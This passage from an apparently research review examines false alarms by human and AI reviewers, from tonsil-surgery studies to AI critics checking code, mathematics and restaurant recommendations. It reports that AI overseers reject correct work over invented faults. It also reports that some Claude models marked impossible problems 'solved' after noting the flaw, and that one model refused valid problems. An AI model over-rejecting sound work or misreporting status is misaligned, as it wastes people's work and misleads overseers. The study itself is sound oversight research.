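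The study also can't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody established which of the 389 children had diseased tonsils. The doctors may have been applying a very broad standard shared across the profession. *Indications for tonsillectomy stratified by the level of evidence*, a modern medical review, lists stomach ache with fever, arthritis and bronchopneumonia among the old justifications for the operation. Bakwin thought doctors tended to diagnose large tonsils as a serious ailment when they were a normal variation. If he was right, many of the recommendations were exaggerated objections.

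The association made matters worse by rechecking only the children who had passed. Safer Healthcare Ireland's *Tonsillectomy* (2011) quotes the health researcher John Wennberg, who explains that the association wanted no child who needed the operation to go without it. Under this procedure, another examination could add a child to the surgical list but never remove one. Wennberg suspected that further rounds would have put virtually all of the remaining 65 on the list. At 45% a round, six more rounds would have left about two off it. The olympiad pipeline that requires a proof to pass five checks in a row carries the same risk, although a verifier with a low false-alarm rate makes it far smaller.

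*Do physicians have a bias toward action?* (1991) describes an attempt to replicate a "classic study", apparently this one, in modern paediatrics. Paediatricians read written cases and rated how likely they were to insert drainage tubes in a child's eardrums, order an X-ray or refer the child to an emergency room. The researchers then showed other doctors the cases in which the first group was least likely to act. The second group was more inclined to insert ear tubes (p = 0.004). They were also more inclined to order X-rays, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.076), and the abstract reports no such shift for emergency referrals.

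Chance could explain some of this. If the first doctors' ratings were noisy, some of the lowest-rated cases would have scored low by luck, and new doctors would tend to rate those higher. By the same reasoning, new doctors should have been less inclined to act on the highest-rated cases, but they were not. This difference is some evidence of a real lean towards intervention, though it rests mainly on one of three decisions. The cases again had no independently correct answer.

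### When real faults become rare

A relative standard would be especially awkward for oversight, because a successful developer keeps reducing the number of faults that reviewers see. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people widen a category when clear examples of it become rare.

In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and decided whether each was blue. The colours ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, the researchers gradually made blue dots rarer for some students and left the mix unchanged for the others. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The other students' judgements barely changed.

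The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when the change was sudden, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with 800 computer-generated faces. As threatening faces became rare, participants began to see a threat in faces they had previously accepted.

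Their last experiment most resembles the review of written work. Participants played members of an institutional review board, which decides whether a study on people may go ahead. They judged 240 proposals that other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. After 96 proposals, the researchers reduced the share of unethical ones for some participants. Those participants became more likely to reject ethically ambiguous proposals, while participants who saw a constant mix did not.

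The experiment by Levari and colleagues is good evidence that people can apply a stricter standard to the same kind of work because of what else they have been reading. It is weaker evidence about invented objections. Other people's ratings defined how ethical a proposal was, so there was no proof that a rejected proposal was acceptable. The shift concerned ambiguous proposals, and participants gave verdicts without having to name a fault. A code reviewer with the same tendency would probably start by treating an untidy function as a serious problem. The experiment did not test the further step of claiming that the function returns the wrong answer when it does not.

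The effect also does not fully explain the tonsil study. Levari and colleagues' participants had seen many clear instances before these became rare, but the association used new doctors in each round, who had not examined the children removed in earlier rounds. The doctors may have brought expectations from their usual practice, but that is a guess.

### What reviewers learn about their mistakes

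A large body of research points the other way, showing that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which people searched simulated X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. When the share of bags with a weapon fell from 50% to 2%, people missed considerably more of the weapons. Their criterion had shifted, so they needed more evidence before reporting one.

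Lyu and colleagues suspected that feedback explained the conflict. In the dot experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right. People can still notice how often they answer "blue", and if that answer becomes rare, they may compensate by calling more of the ambiguous dots blue. Feedback lets them count their errors too. As blue dots become rarer, a larger share of those errors are false alarms, so people who want to avoid them will say "blue" less often.

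To test this, the team had online participants judge 600 dots with feedback after each answer and another 600 without it, and analysed the results of 51 people. In each condition, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and 10% of the rest. Once blue dots became rare, people grew less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others (sensitivity, or d') stayed roughly constant, so only their cutoff for calling a dot blue had moved.

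A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who did the trials with feedback first did not widen the category in the later trials without it. They seem to have kept the caution they had just learned. A period of feedback might therefore protect reviewers from the widening for a while, although the experiment did not test how long the caution lasts.

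The two effects would do very different damage. If the example critic from the table in the previous section (d' of about 2.12) reviewed 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed, with a cautious criterion of c = 0.5, it would miss about 14 flawed items and reject about 56 sound ones. With c = −0.8, it would miss only two flawed items but reject about 380 sound ones. These settings are made up and probably exaggerate how far people would shift, but they show why it matters which effect a reviewer is subject to.

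Whether a reviewer is more likely to object too slowly or too readily depends on what the reviewer finds out afterwards. A programmer who can run a test learns within minutes whether an objection was right, which resembles the condition with feedback. The risk is that long stretches of good code make the programmer too slow to object. A journal referee, or a contractor who rates AI outputs and never hears about them again, gets no feedback and may begin to treat small weaknesses as real faults.

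Reviewers often get lopsided feedback. An author will usually protest against a false objection, but a missed fault may surface months later or never. A reviewer who hears mainly about false alarms has a strong incentive to keep quiet. Lyu and colleagues gave feedback on every answer, right or wrong, so their results do not settle how people respond to lopsided feedback. Judging dots and shapes is also much simpler than reviewing a proof, where the reviewer must find the doubtful step before deciding whether it is wrong.

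*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is concerned with missed faults. It notes that people who audit AI behaviour may see "a stream of data which is nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch a rare failure. The agenda calls for ways to measure and reduce the biases that come from this imbalance. A test of any remedy should also count false objections, because a reminder that failures occur, for example, might reduce missed faults simply by making auditors readier to object.

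People miss many faults even when faults are not especially rare. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, people who read summaries without critiques missed many of the faults. Planting serious mistakes in a manuscript, like the weapons in the luggage images, would test whether referees who allege serious flaws can also find ones that are known to be there.

### Why a person might want to find fault

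A person who agrees to review something may feel that an empty report looks like a failure to do the job. This is plausible, but neither Peters and Ceci nor the American Child Health Association varied what they asked reviewers to do, so their results cannot show how much this pressure mattered. Levari and colleagues' experiments count somewhat against it as an explanation for the widening. If participants had called purple dots blue because they thought the researchers expected a steady supply of blue ones, warning them that blue dots would become rarer or paying them for consistency should have relieved the pressure. The widening occurred anyway. But these participants only pressed a key, and a reviewer who has to write a critique may feel the pressure more strongly.

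Blame can have the same effect. Doctors have traditionally treated missing an illness as a worse mistake than treating a healthy person as ill. Doctors who think this way will accept more false alarms to miss fewer illnesses, which may be right if the treatment is cheap and safe. But tonsil surgery was not safe. According to Time, Bakwin attributed about 80 deaths a year to overdoses of anaesthetic. Reviewers of AI work face a similar imbalance if their employer investigates every fault they miss but never counts the hours that authors spend on false objections.

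Fault-finding can also improve a critic's reputation. In her 1983 study *Brilliant but Cruel*, the psychologist Teresa Amabile gave students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews. The Dish (2014) reports that there were 55 students and that the same person had written both reviews. Amabile removed the reviewer's name and altered the wording to make the reviews favourable or unfavourable. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023), a summary of her work, reports that the students judged the negative reviewers more intelligent than the positive ones.

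The experiment shows how readers see critics, not that critics invent faults to benefit from it. Book reviews are also a matter of taste, so an unfavourable one may contain no false claims. Progress Focused describes an earlier article that comes closer to critics' behaviour, in which people gave more negative ratings when they believed their audience had a higher status than they did. Amabile thought her results supported the view that people who feel intellectually insecure criticise to make a good impression. Neither study measured whether the additional criticism was accurate, and a nervous reviewer might mention real faults that a relaxed one would let pass.

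Readers also found the negative reviewers significantly less likeable, according to the abstract of Amabile's paper as quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. How a reviewer weighs looking smart against being liked probably depends on who reads the critique. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code has to keep working with that colleague. An anonymous referee can impress the editor without the author learning who wrote the review, and a contractor who criticises a model's output has no author to offend.

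## How often AI models reject correct code and reasoning

False alarms are easier to measure in AI critics than in referees or doctors, because researchers can confirm that a program or worked solution is correct before the critic sees it. Some models have rejected nine in ten correct programs, while recent reasoning models deny full marks to fewer than one in ten correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems.

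### Correct programs

Before their study of code reviewers described earlier, Jin and Chen gave three models over 700 correct programs in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). Most came from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks with reference solutions. The rest were corrected versions of the programs in QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects. The models saw the task description and the code, but no test results.

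Jin and Chen compared three prompts. In one, they asked only whether the code met the requirement. In another, they also asked for an explanation, and in the full prompt they asked for an explanation and a repaired program if the answer was no.

Longer prompts usually produced more false alarms. GPT-4o, released in 2024, rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 78.0% when it also had to explain, and 89.0% under the full prompt. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, the figures were 22.0%, 30.5% and 33.0%. But on MBPP, Claude rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain (33.9%) than when it did not (43.1%).

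The study included no faulty code, so it could not show whether the longer prompts made the models worse at telling correct code from faulty code or just more inclined to reject code. For their 2026 paper, Jin and Chen tested five models on over 1,400 programs, pairing each correct program with a buggy version written for the same task. The table shows false alarms and missed bugs, in per cent, for the two larger collections.

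| Model and year of release | Prompt | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: missed bugs | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: missed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Verdict only | 26.2 | 2.4 | 35.9 | 3.7 |
| | With explanation | 58.5 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 0.0 |
| | With explanation and fix | 73.2 | 0.0 | 87.9 | near 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | Verdict only | 25.6 | 8.5 | 34.7 | 10.3 |
| | With explanation | 23.2 | 7.3 | 35.1 | 11.1 |
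| | With explanation and fix | 34.1 | 5.5 | 39.6 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Verdict only | 26.2 | 2.4 | 58.5 | 6.6 |
| | With explanation | 34.1 | 1.2 | 55.7 | 6.9 |
| | With explanation and fix | 36.0 | 0.6 | 62.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Verdict only | 57.3 | 17.1 | 74.7 | 3.6 |
| | With explanation | 86.6 | 6.7 | 91.9 | 0.4 |
| | With explanation and fix | 84.1 | 6.1 | 88.2 | 1.9 |
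| Mistral Small 3.1 24B (2025) | Verdict only | 35.9 | 6.7 | 60.9 | 5.3 |
| | With explanation | 31.1 | 14.6 | 47.8 | 7.1 |
| | With explanation and fix | 48.8 | 4.9 | 74.3 | 4.3 |

Every model rejected more than a fifth of the correct programs under every prompt. The full prompt produced more false alarms than the verdict-only prompt for all five models, both on QuixBugs and on the collections in the table. Asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter and Mistral more lenient.

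Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the stricter full prompt led GPT-4o to catch only four more bugs on HumanEval but reject 77 more correct programs. With the log-linear correction, GPT-4o's sensitivity (d') was about 2.6 with the verdict-only prompt and 2.1 with the full prompt, while its criterion fell from about −0.6 to −1.7. The 2.1 is a rough estimate because GPT-4o missed no bugs under the full prompt, so the correction strongly affects the result. Still, the full prompt seems to have made GPT-4o more willing to reject code without making it better at telling good code from bad.

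The smaller differences in the table may not be real. Jin and Chen report results for the full prompt again as the baseline for a filter that runs each proposed repair. In that baseline, Gemini's false-alarm rate on HumanEval is 25.0% rather than 34.1%, which eliminates the prompt's apparent effect on Gemini, while Claude's rate is 46.0% rather than 36.0%. GPT-4o's verdict-only rate on HumanEval is 47.6% in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 paper. The safest finding here is the steep rise in GPT-4o's false alarms under longer prompts, which appears in both papers.

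Some of the false alarms may also be fair complaints because, as Jin and Chen acknowledge, a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a task. MBPP usually describes a task in a single sentence, which leaves much unspecified, and all five models rejected more reference solutions there than on HumanEval. The programs are also short and self-contained, and a reviewer of a large codebase faces different problems. The results are weak evidence about current models, since the newest one tested dates from September 2025.

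### What the models claimed was wrong

The two most common reasons for rejecting correct code were alleged faulty logic, which ranked first for every model, and invented requirements. Alleged boundary errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, appeared in 13.2% of the explanations and misreadings of the task in 11.7%, making both almost as common as invented requirements. Together these four categories cover 87.2% of the explanations.

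A model might make the boundary complaint that the loop in the `has_duplicate` function from the first section never reaches the last number in the list. The programmer can refute this by running the function on the list 1, 2, 2, where the repetition appears only at the last number. A claim that the function "lacks the necessary comparison logic" is harder to answer because it doesn't imply a wrong result for any particular input.

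The models also gave wrong reasons for rejecting broken code. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the explanations for correct rejections with the known bugs. On HumanEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right type of bug in 65.0% of these cases, GPT-4o in 59.1% and Llama in 44.2%. All the models described the symptoms correctly more than 90% of the time, but this is a weak test because a symptom like "incorrect output" fits almost any complaint.

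In one example, a function that counts the digits of a number looped until the number equalled 12 instead of 0. The model correctly identified that the loop ended at the wrong time, but reported that the digit-counting logic was missing. The explanations named the right type of bug 81% of the time when logic really was missing, but named the wrong type 55% of the time when the code contained superfluous logic. The model may tend to report missing logic whatever the code looks like, which would explain both this pattern and many of the false alarms.

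### Does asking for a reason bias the verdict?

Jin and Chen think that a model asked to justify its verdict and repair the code starts to assume that there is a defect. Writing the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict, because the full prompt requires a bare yes or no before the explanation and the repair, and a language model cannot go back to change its answer. The only exception would be a model that reasons privately before it answers.

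The cause must therefore lie in the prompt, which the model reads in full before it writes anything. A request to explain why the code fails and then fix it may suggest that the code does fail. In the full prompt, both requests apply only if the answer is no, so most of the instructions concern rejection. But this can't fully explain the false alarms, because the middle prompt asks for an explanation whether the answer is yes or no, and GPT-4o's false alarms on HumanEval still more than doubled. Jin and Chen used only one wording for each prompt and warn that small changes in phrasing can change the results. Isolating the effect of the repair request would require testing it in several wordings and also asking for a repair after a yes.

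Because the model gives its verdict first, its explanation can contradict that verdict. Jin and Chen found 61 such contradictions by GPT-4o, and in 93% of them it had rejected the code and then argued that it was fine. Gemini contradicted its verdict 147 times, but in 88% of those cases it had accepted the code and then described a defect. GPT-4o's contradictions were few compared with its hundreds of false alarms, so when it wrongly rejected code, its explanation usually argued for that verdict.

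If the order of analysis and judgement matters, a model should judge code more accurately when it analyses the code first. Jin and Chen (2025) tested two prompts that required analysis first and did not ask for a repair. One had the model list the task's requirements and check the code against each before deciding. The other had it summarise what the program should do, then what the code actually does, and compare the two. With the comparison prompt, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval dropped from 47.6% to 14.6%.

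Jin and Chen write that both prompts did better across all models and datasets, but their results contain exceptions. False alarms fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons with the verdict-only prompt, stayed the same in one and rose in three. GPT-4o's false alarm rate on MBPP, for instance, rose from 36.3% to 51.7% when it had to list the requirements first. The study also included no buggy programs, so the improvement might only mean that the new prompts made the models more willing to accept any program.

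Putting the analysis first also may not help if the model already leans towards a verdict when it begins to write. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, looked for this tendency in models that check mathematical solutions step by step. They had noticed that the written checks often seemed to defend a decision already made. In one case, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, rejected a step that correctly calculated the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle, objecting that the diagram did not make clear which side was the length, which makes no difference to the area.

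To test the idea, the team ran a model many times on the same correct solutions and kept the solutions it accepted in some runs and rejected in others. They recorded the model's internal activity at the blank line before the paragraph that checks a given step, and calculated the average difference between runs in which the model then accepted the step and runs in which it rejected it. They then added this difference to the model's activity while it checked new solutions. With the most effective setting, Qwen3-8B made 56.5% fewer wrongful rejections on a set of competition problems. The opposite adjustment, built from flawed solutions, reduced wrongful acceptances by a third.

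So the verdict is at least partly determined before the model writes the paragraph meant to justify it. The paragraph may still matter. After the adjustment, the model often wrote a better check, with the arithmetic worked out, and that may have contributed to the better verdicts. The team also picked the best of many settings and ran the detailed test on only one small model.

### Correct and flawed mathematics

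Zhou and colleagues also report results separately for correct and flawed solutions, so false alarms can be compared across levels of difficulty. They used ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, a similar test based on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition. The table gives the false alarm rate and the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model correctly identified the faulty step.

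| Model and year of release | Grade-school problems: false alarms | Errors located | Omni-MATH: false alarms | Errors located | Hard2Verify: false alarms | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | 4.1 | 61.8 | 16.6 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 3.1 | 68.6 | 12.0 | 29.0 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 3.6 | 54.6 | 26.6 | 53.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-14B (2025) | 1.6 | 61.4 | 19.8 | 59.6 | 14.6 | 18.5 |

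All four models seldom faulted correct solutions to grade-school problems but did so far more often on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench. On Omni-MATH, the two newer models, though much smaller, located many more errors than the older two but also raised more false alarms. On Hard2Verify, each of the four models found less than a fifth of the errors. The two Qwen3 models used a slower "thinking" mode on Hard2Verify but not on the other problems, so their results are not strictly comparable across columns. The Hard2Verify percentages suggest that the set contains only 42 correct solutions. If so, a single solution shifts the false-alarm rate by more than two percentage points.

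These are open models, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. One result for a stronger model, GPT-5, is hard to believe. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 (released in 2023 and 2025) on grade-school and competition problems. The two models correctly accepted between 72.9% and 97.1% of the error-free solutions, but found the first wrong step in no more than 10% of the flawed ones. On similar problems, Qwen3-8B found it in more than half. GPT-5 is far more capable than Qwen3-8B, so its much lower score probably comes from how the study asked the question or matched the steps, and is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 can check mathematics.

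The best recent figures for leading models come from Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They had nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 (2024) to GPT-6 Astra (2026), grade 861 correct solutions to grade-school and competition problems on a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. If any grade below 3 counts as a false alarm, the false-alarm rates ranged from 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) to 9.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

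Even these low rates may overstate how often models invent objections. A model that took off one mark for a slightly untidy explanation would count as rejecting the solution, although that complaint is closer to a nitpick. A few of the solutions, which came from standard benchmarks, may also contain real mistakes. However, the problems are easy for these models, since each of the nine solved at least 94.7% of them without help, so the rates are not a reliable guide to what would happen on research mathematics.

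The task could explain the contrast with the code studies, but the age of the models probably matters too. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which rejected many correct programs, also often rejected correct mathematics in the original ProcessBench results.

### Flawed reasoning that models accept

Sun and colleagues mainly studied the opposite error, accepting flawed work. They took correct solutions and damaged the reasoning but kept the final answer. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, had a model replace the argument with circular reasoning, or removed a fact from the question so that the solution relied on a number that was no longer given. This gave them 1,001 flawed solutions.

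Models that had almost never faulted good solutions gave many of these full marks. The worst, o1, passed 74.8% of them, compared with 48.4% for GPT-5 (2025), 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and 16.6% for Claude Fable 5 (2026), the best of the nine. When the final answer was also wrong, no model passed more than 2.6%. That comparison is slightly unfair because an AI model had written the wrong-answer solutions in its own style. When the researchers had that model imitate the style of the originals in a new set of 240, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11%, but other models still rejected nearly all of them.

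A model grading a solution can fill in an argument that is missing from it. In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the task is to find the number of trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that the answer is 20. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with an equation that the solution does not contain. Astra's reading was generous but not absurd, since the solution does mention that 20 and its double add up to 60.

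Whether a model is too lenient also depends on the standard. Another solution concerns a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. It says that 40 miles remain after the first stop, so the stops are 25 miles apart, without writing out 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) noticed the gap and excused it. The experiment's grading instructions told models to penalise logical leaps, so the researchers count excusing the gap as an error. But under the rules in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, a critic should not report a gap this easy to fill. All nine models did badly on solutions with a missing step, so some of their apparent leniency comes from this choice of standard. Passing a solution that uses a number missing from the question is harder to excuse.

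Sun and colleagues argue that the models judge a solution less strictly once they recognise its answer as correct. To test this on four open models, they took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models reversed their verdict in 50.5% to 87.3% of cases. Copying over only the internal activity produced by the wrong answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the final answer influences the verdict, but it does not prove that the right answer had kept the models from noticing the original flaw, because a model may reject the altered solution solely for its wrong answer.

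The same habit would also keep false alarms down. A correct solution nearly always ends in the right answer, so a model that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept most correct solutions even if it judges reasoning poorly. A critic cannot do this with a proof, where the statement to be proved is known from the start, or with a program it cannot run. If the models' low false-alarm rates in mathematics depend on comparing answers, the rates should be higher for proofs and for programs the critic cannot run. Nobody has tested this directly, and comparing the results for code and mathematics cannot settle it, because the studies used different models and prompts.

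The results on Hard2Verify suggest that models can be lenient on harder mathematics too, though some of the misses may be rejections that named the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues also describe earlier research in which models repeatedly accepted incorrect work, especially when a model checked its own work or that of a related model, or when a weak model checked a stronger one. The last case matters most for oversight, because the critic may be less capable than the system it checks.

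### Scientific papers

A scientific paper seldom has a single answer to compare against, and nobody can certify that every claim in it is sound, so the available evidence gives precision rather than a false-alarm rate. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, GPT-5.5 (2026) with the less structured prompt made just under one clearly false complaint per machine-learning paper. Its precision was at most 91%, because the panel counted ambiguous complaints separately from clearly false ones.

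The high share of false complaints about mathematics in that audit is not comparable to the false-alarm rates on school and competition problems, because it is a percentage of complaints, not of correct work. If a reviewer accepted hundreds of correct equations and its only two complaints were wrong, its share of false complaints would be 100%, even though its false-alarm rate would be low.

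## How instructions, answer formats and supporting explanations change the false-alarm rate

A critic's false-alarm rate depends partly on how it is asked to judge the work and what else it is shown. Jin and Chen's code reviewers rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair. Other researchers have varied the worker's description of how it checked its work, the verdicts a model may choose from, the wording of the request and the opinion of an earlier reviewer.

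### Accounts of checking that accompany the work

AI systems often describe how they reached an answer, and a confident description might lead a critic to approve bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* tested this on five AI overseers, each of which acts as both critic and judge by accepting or rejecting a recommendation and giving a reason.

The researchers built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville and requires a low price, good food and good service. The overseer sees the price levels of four restaurants, seven review excerpts and an assistant's recommendation. In the sound version, the assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets all three requirements. In the flawed version, it recommends Chateau West, which is too expensive, and in one excerpt a reviewer complains about an $80 meal there.

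Within each version, the recommendation and the evidence stayed the same, while the assistant's account of its checking, which the paper calls a procedural trace, varied. Each overseer saw every recommendation with no account, a four-step summary, a longer walkthrough that declared each requirement satisfied, and a still fuller account. The fullest account added that the assistant had specifically re-examined the requirement that the flawed recommendation breaks. The researchers also varied whether each excerpt named the restaurant it described. Every overseer judged every combination three times, which gave 4,551 usable judgments.

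The overseers rejected 99.3% of the flawed recommendations when there was no account and 100% when there was a detailed one, so the accounts did not lead them to miss more flawed recommendations. In 98% of those rejections, they named the requirement that the restaurant failed. But they also rejected more correct recommendations when they were given an account. When the excerpts had no restaurant names, the pooled false-alarm rate was 39% without an account, 50% with the summary and 60% with either longer version.

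Most of the increase came from the three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The table gives their false-alarm rates in per cent.

| Overseer | No names, no account | No names, fullest account | Names, no account | Names, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58 | 96 | 25 | 65 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53 | 75 | 26 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 58 | 5 | 30 |

False-alarm rates rose much less for the other two overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Without names, one rate rose from 22% to 30% and the other from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant. Adding the names reduced false alarms in all five models, but in the three open-weight models the rate still rose as the account grew.

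The researchers conclude that the accounts made the overseers more suspicious without making them worse at telling good recommendations from bad. Without names, the criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58 as the accounts grew more detailed, while sensitivity, d', stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. But the claim about d' rests on very few judgments. The overseers missed about four of 285 flawed recommendations without an account and none with a detailed one. If they had missed the same four with the detailed account, d' would have dropped from 2.4 to about 1.9. The trade-off is clearer, as the detailed account came with about four more caught errors and about 60 more rejections of correct recommendations.

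It is also unclear what in the accounts raised suspicion, because the fuller ones contained more claims of checking and were longer. The researchers think the claims mattered, partly because false alarms stopped rising between the two longest versions. An equally long account with no claims of checking would have been a better test.

### When "not proven" becomes "wrong"

Two AI models sorted the reasons the overseers gave for all 934 false alarms, and two people who sorted a sample of 103 mostly agreed with the models. When the excerpts had no names, about 60% of the reasons were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That is a fair complaint about the evidence but a poor reason to call the recommendation wrong. The overseers could only accept or reject, so an unsure overseer could not indicate this in its verdict.

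Putting names on every excerpt eliminated this complaint. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the overseer rejected the recommendation because no review confirmed one of the requirements. For example, if no excerpt mentions the service at Le Sel, an overseer that rejects Le Sel for this reason has treated an unproven recommendation as a wrong one. Such rejections became more common as the accounts grew, even with names on every excerpt. From no account to the fullest one, they rose from 11 to 22 for MiniMax and from 3 to 15 for Qwen, by one AI model's count.

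The reasons overseers give for a rejection are an unreliable guide to its cause. Across all the overseers, "not proven" rejections increased from about 60 to about 170 when the researchers added the names. Adding names should not have created new doubts of this kind. More likely, some overseers would have rejected the recommendation anyway and gave whatever reason was still available.

Most of the other false alarms in the condition with names cited real negative evidence, such as one bad review of a restaurant. The overseer may have exaggerated the importance of this evidence, but in a few cases a reasonable person might agree with the overseer.

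An overseer's confidence would help screen out false alarms for some models but not others. Gemma's confidence averaged 91.3 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 75.6 when it wrongly rejected one. Qwen, which raised the most false alarms, averaged 94.9 and 94.4 respectively.

A detailed account could still be worthwhile if missed errors do enough harm. At the rates for excerpts without names, overseers who reviewed 500 flawed and 500 sound recommendations with no account would miss 7 of the flawed ones (1.4%) and reject 195 of the sound ones (39%). With a detailed account, they would miss none but raise 300 false alarms. The detailed account would therefore prevent 7 misses but add 105 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

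That ratio is rough because the 1.4% comes from about four judgments. It also assumes that half the work is flawed. If only one recommendation in 20 were flawed, the same rates would give 0.7 fewer misses and about 200 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be about 285 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify the trade.

These results all come from one kind of task, in which each flawed recommendation broke exactly one requirement and the evidence against it was always visible. A detailed account might help a critic find a subtle error, or help to hide one, but the experiment could not have detected either effect. The researchers did not have people judge the same recommendations, so nobody knows whether human reviewers would react to the accounts in the same way. The two steady overseers share a developer, so it is hard to say what kept them steady.

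### Giving a model a way to report a flaw

The verdicts a model can choose from also affect the false-alarm rate. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other contained a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on ground that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by 3.49 mm. The impossible version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downwards at that end. Two independent calculation methods confirmed every answer.

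This experiment tests whether models object to the statement of a problem, which is different from criticising finished work. A false alarm here means the model refused a valid problem.

In the main run, the models could mark a problem "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt suggested that a problem might be flawed. Ten of the 14 models refused none of the 30 valid problems. GPT-5.5 refused one, Gemini 3.1 Pro three and Gemini 3.8 Flash four. But gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, refused 14, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand and not a fault in the problem.

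The models' more common mistake was to accept impossible problems, sometimes after stating the flaw. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 such problems. According to AI raters, all 12 replies stated the flaw, and in 11 the model then answered a corrected problem and marked the original as solved. An engineer could see this by reading the reply, but a program that read only the status would miss it.

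Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with a form that replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows how many problems fell into each category under each form. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because its run hit a usage limit.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected | Valid problems rejected | Valid problems solved |
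|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 0 | 28 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 0 → 2 | 24 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 1 → 0 | 29 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 0 → 2 | 11 → 7 |

Across the four models, rejections of impossible problems rose from 48 to 105 out of 106, while false alarms rose from one to four. If the models had only become more willing to reject problems, false alarms would have risen much more. Sensitivity (d'), calculated roughly from the pooled counts, was about 2.1 under the old form and 3.9 under the new one. Some of the improvement may come from better reporting of flaws the models had already noticed, but Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw in most of its earlier misses, so the new form may also have prompted it to check.

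Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems under the new form. False alarms explain only part of the loss, since Sonnet 5.5 solved four fewer valid problems without rejecting any. The differences are small enough that some could be due to chance. In four runs under the old form, Opus 5 rejected between 12 and 29 of the same impossible problems.

An explicit warning had similar effects. On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also told all 14 models to check for missing, contradictory or impossible data before solving, and let them give the status "flawed". Every model that had missed an impossible problem now rejected more impossible problems, but five models raised more false alarms, up to three in nine valid problems. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine impossible problems without the warning. With it, GPT-5.5 also rejected two valid ones, and the number of pairs in which it handled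 both problems correctly fell from seven to four.

In a smaller part of the study, Yang and Wang did test finished work, using 21 worked solutions to standard mechanics problems and a copy of each with one wrong step. Twelve of the 13 models found no fault in any of the clean solutions, and GPT-5.5 wrongly faulted two. All but Claude Haiku 4.5 detected at least 19 of the 21 planted errors. These are among the lowest false-alarm rates reported for recent models on verified work, although a model that faults none of 21 solutions could still have a true rate of about 13%.

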